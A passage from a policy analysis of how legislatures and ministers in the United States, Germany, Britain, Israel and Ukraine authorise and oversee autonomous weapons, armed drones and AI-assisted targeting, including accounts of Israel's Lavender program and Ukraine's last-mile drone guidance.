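In return, Congress requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees every quarter on its offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. Since December 2017 the Pentagon has also had to give them written notice within 48 hours after certain sensitive operations, such as those with a substantial risk of retaliation or collateral effects. Members of both parties then spent more than a year trying to get access to Trump's memorandum. The defence act for 2020 required the secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days whenever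 the president delegated new powers over cyber operations or the secretary approved a plan for using them.

That last duty would be worth copying for autonomous weapons, because their reporting rules cover waivers, approvals, deployments and changes to the directive, but do not specifically require notice when a president or secretary lets a lower-ranking officer activate the weapons. A similar 15-day rule would reveal such a change without requiring the Pentagon to disclose an attack in advance.

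### Could a legislature receive the notice?

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for cyber weapons that act without a person approving each engagement. Within 72 hours of authorising an offensive deployment that might affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The notice would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable harm, and confirm that officials had weighed that harm, but it would not include the underlying intelligence.

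To find out who could receive such a notice, Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on five points: a legal right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish findings, and a remit covering AI or cyber operations. Five of the six meet in closed session and have at least some legal claim to secret information. But the researchers found that almost none of the six could learn of a particular operation while it was under way.

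| Body | Obstacle to notice of an ongoing operation |
|---|---|
| United States: congressional intelligence committees | None for covert action; military operations follow other rules |
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
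| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one body, the American one, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for operations run as covert action. They attribute the pattern to a bargain in which governments gave legislators access to their files and legislators promised in return not to second-guess operations in progress.

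They scored the bodies themselves from the statutes, without a second human coder. As a check, they had three copies of a language model score the same bodies, adding a sixth point on ongoing operations. The copies agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They matched the human scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, though 94 per cent were within one step. All three copies scored ongoing operations as "yes" only for the United States, and as "partial" for Germany. Copies of one model are likely to share misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers would be.

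The choice of bodies matters more. Five of the six mainly oversee intelligence, yet armed forces would run many of these operations. Germany's panel fails largely because a different committee oversees its military. In the American case, Malik and colleagues contrast the quarterly cyber briefings with a 48-hour rule for lethal operations against named people, but overlook another 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations. So the defence committees can already receive notice of some individual military operations, although the 48 hours begin after the operation. If an autonomous program spread through foreign networks for two months, the notice might arrive long after anyone could usefully object.

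Counting the notification deadline from authorisation would fix that, and the same reasoning applies to munitions that search for targets. The American rule on lethal operations is designed for attacks on specific people, so it does not fit well when a munition is looking for any radar on a coast. If activation triggered the notice, it could be given without knowing in advance what the weapon will hit.

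Secrecy need not rule this out. Malik and colleagues point to Canada, where a minister can stop a committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would damage national security. The minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends with the operation. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. They would also let the committee question the officials who reviewed the deployment, since a written assurance is easy to produce. Nobody has tested whether legislators would do this work, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that legislators tend to avoid oversight this laborious.

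## Germany and Britain: parliamentary consent and ministerial discretion

The Bundestag, the elected chamber of Germany's parliament, votes on each armed mission abroad, and its budget committee votes on each large arms contract. British ministers can send forces into combat without a parliamentary vote, under powers inherited from the Crown, and the House of Commons approves defence spending as a whole rather than contract by contract.

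### Germany's "parliamentary army"

In the early 1990s Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government sent warships to monitor an embargo in the Adriatic, airmen to crew NATO radar aircraft over Bosnia, and soldiers to Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats (SPD) challenged these deployments in the Federal Constitutional Court. The Free Democrats, although part of Kohl's coalition, also challenged the flights there.

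On 12 July 1994 the court ruled that Germany could join such missions, but that the government needed the Bundestag's consent for every armed deployment, normally in advance. The judges inferred this requirement from the articles of the constitution that give parliament control over the forces and from German constitutional tradition since 1918, since no article requires consent explicitly. If danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must ask the Bundestag at once and withdraw the forces if the Bundestag refuses.

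The court also protected the executive's powers, holding that the Bundestag can refuse a mission but cannot order one, and that the government decides how a mission is carried out. The defence minister commands the forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes command if Germany is attacked.

A 2005 law set out a procedure for applying the ruling. The government's request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, planned duration and cost, the maximum number of soldiers, and the capabilities of the forces. Parliament can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and can later revoke its consent.

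The Bundestag has never rejected a request, but governments have to work for its consent. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to tie the mission against al-Qaeda to a vote of confidence to be sure of his own coalition's support for sending troops. He won the vote with two more votes than he needed.

Parliament must consent when German soldiers are involved in armed operations or can be expected to be. In 2008 the court applied this rule to German airmen who had flown in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the invasion of Iraq. They did not fire at anyone, but there were concrete signs that they might be drawn into the fighting. Unlike the Trump administration's reading of the American War Powers Resolution, the German test therefore does not depend on whether an enemy can hurt the soldiers. An officer who activates munitions from a ship out of the enemy's reach is still involved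 in an armed operation.

### The long dispute over armed drones

By long-standing practice, the German defence ministry must also bring any purchase above €25 million to the budget committee before signing the contract. This gives members a say in whether a weapon is approved for service, which few other parliaments have.

In 2018 the Bundestag approved the lease of five unarmed Heron TP drones, an Israeli model that can carry missiles. The governing Christian Democrats and SPD had agreed to hold a legal and ethical debate before parliament decided whether to arm them. In 2020 the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, held that debate and asked for the weapons. Her officials argued that a drone crew watching an ambush develop should be able to protect the patrol below.

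Opponents asked whether remote-controlled missiles would make killing too easy and lead to machines that fired on their own. The ministry answered that a soldier would decide on every shot, and that Germany would not copy the American practice of killing suspects far from any battlefield. In December 2020 the leaders of the SPD, the junior partner in the coalition, still blocked the missiles, which the defence minister and the armed forces wanted. The party's co-chairman, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers from killing by joystick, and that the debate had been too short. Its defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned from that post in protest at the decision.

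The SPD led the next government, which agreed in 2021 to allow armed drones. On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved 140 missiles for about €150 million. The drones were to protect German and allied troops on missions the Bundestag had authorised, and a person had to decide on each attack. The coalition ruled out extralegal killings and rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely beyond human control.

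These conditions suited a weapon with a crew. The condition "a person decides on each attack" is easy to check when somebody has to press a button, and it describes the first version of the strait example. The same condition would either forbid munitions that search a coast by themselves or have to be interpreted more loosely to allow them.

### Munitions that can search

In 2025 the ministry ordered small numbers of loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark, for trials. In February 2026 the budget committee approved the first large orders, worth roughly €270 million to each company, mainly for the German brigade in Lithuania. The committee also set a much lower ceiling on follow-on orders than the ministry had proposed.

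Members pressed the ministry about the cost, about reports that Stark's munition had missed its targets in trials, and about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in the company. These are sensible questions for a budget committee, but the issue of human decision-making, which had delayed the Heron for years, played a smaller part in the public debate.

It deserved more attention, because the new munitions come closer to autonomy than the Heron does. When Helsing unveiled its HX-2 in 2024, it said the munition could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a radio link, while allowing a person to stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. That description fits both a munition that finds a truck again after an operator has marked it and one that searches for any truck. The difference could lie in the software or a commander's settings.

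German governments have for years given members of the Bundestag who ask about autonomous weapons much the same assurance, that Germany rejects lethal systems entirely beyond human control. This rules out very little, because if someone sets the area and hours for eight munitions and switches them on, they are not *entirely* beyond human control. To get a clearer answer, a member would have to ask whether the munition may attack an object that no person has selected, and which officer may permit such an attack.

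### Britain: a convention of asking

In Britain the prime minister and cabinet decide on war under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name. No law requires them to ask Parliament. Tony Blair nevertheless put the invasion of Iraq to a vote in March 2003, and in 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate before troops are committed, except in an emergency.

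The convention had its greatest effect in August 2013, when the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion preparing for strikes on the Syrian government after a chemical attack. Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result, although he was not legally bound to. But Theresa May ordered strikes on Syrian chemical sites in April 2018, and Rishi Sunak ordered strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024, both without a prior vote. In 2016 the government declined to write the convention into law, partly to keep such decisions out of the courts. Ministers therefore decide when the convention applies, though a government that misjudges opinion in the Commons may lose its majority there.

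The convention is strongest for large campaigns that ministers announce in advance, and weaker for quick strikes from a distance, which uncrewed weapons make easier. It may never be invoked if these weapons are added to a mission already under way. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) includes £120 million this financial year for a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz. Part of it pays for autonomous drone boats to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats". That wording leaves open whether a person must approve before a boat fires.

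### Who authorised the killing of Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. Two other fighters died with him. The Commons had approved strikes against Islamic State only in Iraq, in a motion that called for a separate vote on Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron had told MPs at the time that he would act first and explain afterwards if a critical British interest was at stake.

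He did so on 7 September, telling the Commons that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain and that there was no other way to stop him. Senior members of the National Security Council, a committee of ministers, had agreed some months before that the armed forces should act if an opportunity arose. The attorney general had advised that this would be lawful, and the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised the strike.

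Elected ministers thus made decisions that commanders often make, and civilian control was very tight. Parliament had no part in that control until 17 days after the strike. Its Intelligence and Security Committee later examined the intelligence and agreed that Khan was a serious threat. But the government would not show the committee the main papers ministers had used to decide, so the committee could not judge how they had weighed the evidence.

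Like Biden's rules, the procedure relied on a named target. Ministers could discuss Khan for months because they knew whom they wanted to kill, and a crew then watched for a chance to strike. If a munition found its own targets, ministers could not discuss each one beforehand.

### The Lords' report and the government's reply

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. In its report of 1 December, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons, publish its yearly spending on military AI, and build human control into every stage of a weapon's life. It also wanted Parliament to have enough time and information to examine the policy. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, called for public understanding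 and democratic endorsement of the technology.

*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) accepted much of the language about human control but few of the specific demands. It rejected the proposed definition, although it was close to the ordinary one. The government feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, and that a ban would cover systems whose users had switched off their autonomy. It also argued that Russia and other adversaries would keep developing such weapons regardless.

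This position has some merit, since the same gun can be autonomous or not depending on its mode. But the refusal also makes Parliament's work harder, because the ministry cannot tell a member how many autonomous weapons Britain has if it does not treat them as a category.

The government replied that its spending on AI is hard to separate out because AI is a component of larger programmes. To allow scrutiny of classified programmes, it promised to share suitable information through "appropriate mechanisms". It did not say which committee would receive the information or when, and it did not offer a vote.

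The British government wants "context-appropriate human involvement", and says the right kind and timing depend on the situation. An engagement at sea or a high-speed air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. People exercise judgement when they test the system, set its parameters and choose targets, as well as during an attack. This standard is flexible, much like the "appropriate" judgement in the Pentagon's directive. The commander's work before midnight in the strait could well satisfy it.

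### Who approves the riskiest uses

The ministry's detailed rules came in November 2024 in a document known as JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover AI in everything from personnel software to weapons. Each project must rate the ethical risk of each use, combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, and the rating determines who must approve it:

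| Ethical risk that remains | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, "or Ministers by exception" |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole department, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other large branch running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Even the most dangerous uses normally go to an unelected civilian, the second permanent secretary, who is a senior civil servant. The rules give no criteria for when a case is exceptional enough to go to a minister. Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions to assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that the forces are using AI responsibly. Members of Parliament receive assurance that the process has worked, rather than the evidence itself.

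Approval depends on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. Suppose officials rate the risk of using searching munitions without limits as severe, then add a boundary, a six-hour timer and a ban on attacks inside the port. If they then judge the risk to be moderate, the navy could approve the use itself. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the people who want the weapon will often help judge whether they do. The rules partly guard against this by giving AI in weapons special attention and requiring projects to consult the ministry's AI and autonomy unit when the risk is high enough.

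JSP 936 applies to AI, so some autonomous weapons might fall outside its rules altogether. The Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with a stored library, and JSP 936 distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones that only perform pre-programmed actions. But it defines AI broadly enough that officials could argue either that the Harpy is covered or that it is not.

For the weapons they cover, the rules usefully require officials to set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable in every agreed setting, and to look again if the setting changes. This requirement might have caught the mistake of giving Patriot the logic of Safeguard. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The rules leave individual activations to the chain of command and its rules of engagement.

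Britain's Ministry of Defence described the rules as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. By late 2025 each of its major organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). These officers oversee compliance, and the boards above them report annually to the second permanent secretary.

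### Did Britain decide to let machines choose?

In late May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister and a former Royal Marine, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but Britain must be able to remove the human "when required" because its adversaries would not hesitate.

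The matter was debated but not decided, and Carns insisted that his view fitted existing policy. He had a case, because the 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is not the same as requiring a person to choose each target. Carns said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that can use its own radar to search a set area for armoured vehicles, fits that description.

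Britain also told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that definition, a weapon is not fully autonomous if officials judge the human involvement appropriate, however limited it is. The proposal to make human involvement optional, which the Financial Times attributed to unnamed officials, would go further than Carns's examples and contradict the policy.

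In the following weeks the government prioritised funding and speed. In June it launched Taskforce RAID to get AI to the forces quickly, with swarms of uncrewed systems among its four priorities. The Ministry of Defence's (2026) investment plan, published on 30 June, allocates £100 million to the taskforce and more than £5 billion to autonomous systems overall. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, adds that ministers exempted the taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls. The organisation also objects that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with a group of AI experts.

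It is unclear whether the exemptions cover JSP 936. If they do, an officer's team would be moving weapons towards service with fewer civilian checks than the ministry had prescribed less than two years earlier, though with ministers' approval. The plan does promise new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister over the summer, continued this policy. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes an agreement of 24 August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy the following month. The article argues that the government should also require testing and be more open about how the forces use the technology.

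Ministers' answers to Parliament have hardly changed. In April 2026 a member asked whether the forces could legally require AI companies to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. Defence minister Luke Pollard replied that the ministry ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). In October another member asked what Britain was doing with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply listed a UN resolution, a series of international conferences and work with NATO (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). After the November talks in Geneva, Pollard told members that Britain had joined the consensus there and repeated the wording about human involvement (UA.News, *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

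So the published policy remained in place after the debate that Carns had joined. But it was already loose enough that the armed forces could move a long way towards machines that choose their own targets without any change to its wording.

### What each parliament can see and stop

| Decision | Bundestag | British Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Political authorisation | Must consent, normally in advance, and can recall the forces | Usually debates large planned campaigns first, but has no legal veto |
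| Approval for service | Budget committee votes on contracts above €25 million | Approves the defence budget as a whole and can question ministers about a weapon |
| Rules of engagement | Can set the limits of the mission, but the ministry writes the rules | Ministers and commanders write the rules, mostly in secret |
| Activation | No vote; the government reports on the mission | No vote; ministers may choose to explain |
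| Engagement | Can investigate afterwards | Can investigate afterwards, with less access to papers |

The Bundestag is clearly stronger than the British Parliament in the first two rows, but its advantage shrinks quickly in the rows below. In July 2009 the German defence ministry relaxed the rules on when soldiers in Afghanistan could shoot, without a Bundestag vote. That September a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. The bombing killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. Bundestag members had approved the mission, but they had no more influence over Klein's order than British MPs had over the strike on Khan.

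Members of the Bundestag could do much more about the bombing afterwards. The constitution lets the Bundestag's defence committee become a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of the committee's members can force it to do so. The committee questioned Klein, senior officials and ministers over the bombing. Franz Josef Jung, who had been defence minister at the time of the bombing, had already left the cabinet over his handling of information about the civilian dead. In Feaver's terms, an inquiry that the opposition can start raises the chance of detection, even if the governing parties would prefer not to investigate.

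British ministers can act faster than German ministers, and a prime minister who acts without a vote still answers to the Commons within days. Germany's exception for imminent danger narrows that advantage. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled on a 2011 military evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote. It held that the government did not have to seek consent once the operation was over, but had to inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail. A six-hour activation of an autonomous weapon could easily be over before members met.

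### Consent to a mission and consent to its machines

A government can argue that approval of a mission covers any lawful weapons the forces take with them. The 1994 ruling supports this argument by leaving the conduct of missions to the executive, and no parliament votes on whether a patrol should carry rifles or machine guns. Members who approve an armed mission know that officers will choose the weapons.

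The argument is weaker when the choice of weapon changes what members thought they were limiting. A German mandate caps the number of soldiers, which also roughly limits how much force they can use. Twenty operators who each guide one munition at a time can make at most 20 attacks at once. If the munitions find their own targets, the same 20 people might launch 200 without any change to the number of soldiers, area or duration in the mandate.

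The Bundestag could receive almost identical requests for the two versions of the strait mission. The difference would belong in the section on the forces' capabilities, but German requests usually list broad functions there, such as reconnaissance, transport and medical care. A phrase like "engagement of coastal targets" would cover both a munition that needs an operator's approval to strike and one that does not.

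A weapon can also leave the area that members of parliament approved if its navigation fails, even though the mandate binds the government that sent it. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but the Financial Times reports that Latvian officers also discussed whether the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

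When the budget committee approved the loitering munitions in February 2026, its members could examine the price and the trials but could not know where the forces would use them, so the vote did not settle their deployment. Stationing the munitions with the brigade in Lithuania does not require a parliamentary mandate either, because the brigade is there to deter an attack and is not expected to fight. If Russia attacked, the government could act at once and ask parliament for consent afterwards, when the munitions might already have been launched.

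The dispute over the Heron suggests that members of the Bundestag did not think consent to a mission was enough. They had approved the mission in Afghanistan year after year, but still insisted on deciding separately whether its drones should carry missiles. The case for a separate decision is stronger when the weapon also selects its own targets.

Without new legislation, the German government could state in each request for the Bundestag's consent to a deployment whether the forces will have weapons that select their own targets, and what kinds of target those weapons may attack. It could leave out times and places that would help an enemy. Because members cannot amend a request, they would have to negotiate over it beforehand, as coalition parties already do. In Britain, the House of Commons could ask for a similar statement. Its 2014 and 2015 motions on strikes against Islamic State recorded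 that the government would not send troops into ground combat, so members have already made their support depend on how force would be used. The British statement would be a political promise that ministers could break, and a minister acting in an emergency would not need to make it.

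## Israel and Ukraine: decisions passed down in wartime

Germany and Britain wrote most of their rules in peacetime. Israel and Ukraine, also democracies, had enemy forces inside their borders when they had to decide who could approve attacks. Israel's army leaders let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that more senior officers used to decide on. In Ukraine, jamming has moved part of the decision from the drone's operator to its software.

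Lavender and The Gospel, the Israeli programs that drew the most attention, are decision-support software that recommends targets, not autonomous weapons. They are still relevant because officers approved strikes in bulk under limits fixed in advance, which is close to what a commander does when activating autonomous munitions for a night.

### The order of 7 October 2023

Israel's *Basic Law* on the military (1976) places the army under the authority of the cabinet as a whole and puts the defence minister in charge on the cabinet's behalf. The chief of the general staff, the army's highest officer, is subordinate to that minister. The law establishes who can overrule whom, but it does not list the attacks that need a minister's approval. Practice has filled part of this gap. In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman describes prime ministers personally approving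 assassinations, which is possible when the list of names is short.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostage. At 1 p.m. that day, a senior army command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of places in Gaza, including those linked to low-ranking militants, and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, in an investigation summarised in Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. The Times reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 people, over 25 of whom had helped to approve or select strikes.

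Eight months earlier +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call had published similar figures from six unnamed intelligence officers, in an investigation archived as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The two accounts compare as follows:

| Civilians a strike could endanger | The New York Times | +972's officers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Usually none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | None, if the target was a low-ranking militant |
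| Low-ranking militants, from October 2023 | Up to 20 | Up to 15 or 20, though one officer recalled a temporary cut to 5 |
| Senior commanders | More than 100 in some cases | More than 100 in some cases |
| Low-ranking militants, later | Half the earlier limit, from November 2023 | A lower limit, then few such strikes at all |

The army confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, so the change is well established. It also said that it had always acted lawfully. The exact numbers depend on documents the newspaper saw and on officers who mostly spoke anonymously, some of whom may have spoken to both outlets.

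A second order, issued late on 8 October, capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. If every strike had used its full allowance of 20, officers would have reached the cap after 25 strikes, and the army wanted to carry out thousands quickly. Military sources told the Times that the cap was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. The command dropped the cap two days later. Officers still had a limit for each strike but no limit on how many they could approve, so a minister who knew only the figure of 20 could not have worked out how many civilians the campaign might kill.

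One case shows what the new rules permitted. In 2014 the army warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, before bombing his house, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites its own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count does not rely on the unnamed officers' accounts, but it cannot show who approved each strike.

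In the American campaign against Islamic State, a strike with the same expected harm would have needed approval from a much more senior officer. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, a four-star general. For low-ranking targets, the usual limit was zero expected civilian deaths.

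### What Lavender recommended, and who set it up

The Gospel marks buildings, while Lavender marks people. According to +972's sources, Lavender compares data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with the records of known militants and rates from 1 to 100 how likely each person is to be a militant. Everyone above a chosen rating goes on a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 names at its peak.

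About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the evidence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, before considering the expected civilian deaths. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the software had mistaken for a militant, such as someone using a relative's old phone.

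If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. The true number could have been higher, because staff lowered the required rating on days when they ran short of targets, and the accuracy check covered only the settings in use when it was done. A source who had worked with the program's data team said its training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Technical staff chose who counted as an operative and what rating was required, so they were partly deciding whom the army could kill. On another occasion, an officer added about 1,200 names to a system that tracked when targets went home, and later called this a serious decision that nobody senior had made.

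The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom officers could attack. The IDF said analysts had to verify each target independently, and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military value. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

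The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A ceiling of 20 is also compatible with individual assessments, provided officers still weigh each strike that falls below it. The accounts disagree mainly about whether officers did so. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot settle such claims without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence suggests the programs' main purpose is speed rather than accuracy.

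Even careful officers would have had poor estimates of how many civilians were near a target. The Times found that the army often based these estimates on mobile phone activity across a wide area, whereas it had previously tended to watch the targeted building. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that data from phone masts locates people imprecisely, and that power cuts and damage to Gaza's network made the data worse. A crowded building may look empty if the families inside cannot charge their phones.

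One of +972's sources defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief clearly affected some officers, and a program does not get angry. But the army's leaders set the permitted number of civilian deaths in the same days and the same mood, and a program working within that number does not correct it.

### What ministers and lawyers are said to have known

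Army lawyers seem to have known about the limits. One unnamed officer told +972 that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" to so much expected civilian harm. The department may have approved the limits as maximums and expected officers to assess each strike within them.

There is less evidence about the role of ministers. Ynet attributes the order of 7 October to the army's command and names no minister who approved or read it. The security cabinet formally approved the war that night, several hours after the order, though Israeli law lets the army take defensive action without waiting for a cabinet vote. Three days into the war, at about the time the command dropped the daily cap, the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, told troops near Gaza, "I have released all restraints". The remark, which the International Court of Justice later quoted,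 suggests that officers were doing what the government wanted, but it does not show that Gallant knew the figures.

As far as the published evidence shows, authority moved down within the army, from senior to mid-ranking officers, rather than from ministers to soldiers. Ministers still had the power to stop this, so if they knew about the order and let it stand, they accepted it. If they did not know, the army changed how many civilians it was willing to kill without a decision by officials accountable to voters, and Israel's legal hierarchy made no practical difference.

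### Why authority moved down, and how much of it returned

A senior officer told the Times that the army believed Israel faced an existential threat. Attackers were still in Israeli towns, Hezbollah might invade from Lebanon, and senior commanders could not approve thousands of strikes in a few hours. This is a strong argument for delegating approval on 7 October, but a much weaker one two weeks later, when the army reportedly adopted Lavender's lists. Striking a low-ranking militant asleep at home is less urgent than intercepting a missile, and an officer could usually have taken longer over the decision.

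By then the pressure came mostly from the number of targets. The army had raised that number itself by deciding that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for an hour would take 100 officers a month of 12-hour days. The army could have kept the slower checks by attacking fewer people. Whether to bomb thousands of low-ranking men in their family homes was also a political question, with consequences for hostages, allies and any later peace, and ministers had days or weeks to discuss it.

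According to Ynet, the army halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes, starting in November 2023. In April 2024, +972's sources said the army had stopped mass-producing low-ranking targets, partly because of American pressure and partly to save bombs. These changes reduced what officers could approve, but neither returned the power to approve strikes to senior commanders.

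The Times also found that the army had often failed to investigate strikes thoroughly or punish wrongdoing. This meant officers could expect less punishment for breaking their instructions, but the limits were so loose that officers had less reason to exceed them. A strike that killed 19 civilians could comply with the order of 7 October, and even perfect records of it would have shown an officer doing what the command allowed.

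### Who sets the rules in Ukraine

Ukraine's president is supreme commander of the armed forces and proposes the defence minister to parliament. The general staff plans operations, and since 2024 a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, has specialised in drones. The clearest rule on autonomy comes from the civilians at the defence ministry. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons.

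Ukraine thus has a prohibition but has not published who may grant an exception, who checks compliance, or what counts as verification. The meaning of verification matters most for drones that lose their radio link. If a person must confirm the target as the drone closes in, any attack by a drone that has lost contact breaks the rule. Ukrainian forces evidently act as if marking the target beforehand is enough, which would make thousands of ordinary attacks compliant.

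In practice, Ukrainian units decide a great deal. Since 2025 they have been able to earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits and exchange the points for drones in a government-run online market. Officials choose what to list and how many points each kind of hit earns, so they influence the fighting through incentives as well as orders. But a unit's commander chooses among the drones on offer, and its crews choose the targets. The videos also give Kyiv evidence of what units hit, but a drone with no radio link sends back no video, so its crew needs a second drone to film the result.

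Civilian leaders get more involved when an attack could change the war. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in by lorry, hitting 41 aircraft by its own count. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations had taken more than 18 months, and Ukrainian officials said he had supervised them personally. Ukraine also said that when some of the drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and their warheads detonated automatically on detecting a target. Crews use similar guidance every day without asking anyone in Kyiv for approval.

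### What Ukraine uses in 2026, and how anyone knows

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact before they reach a target. The usual remedy is "last-mile" guidance. An operator finds a vehicle on the drone's camera and marks it, and software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person has selected the target.

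Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who studies combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, says many Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on their own after losing their signal. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays his interview with Business Insider. One such drone, the Hornet, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection when it dives steeply, so this ability is useful even without jamming.

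The defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That is a growth rate, so the number of strikes could still be small. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for the operator's judgement to become outdated.

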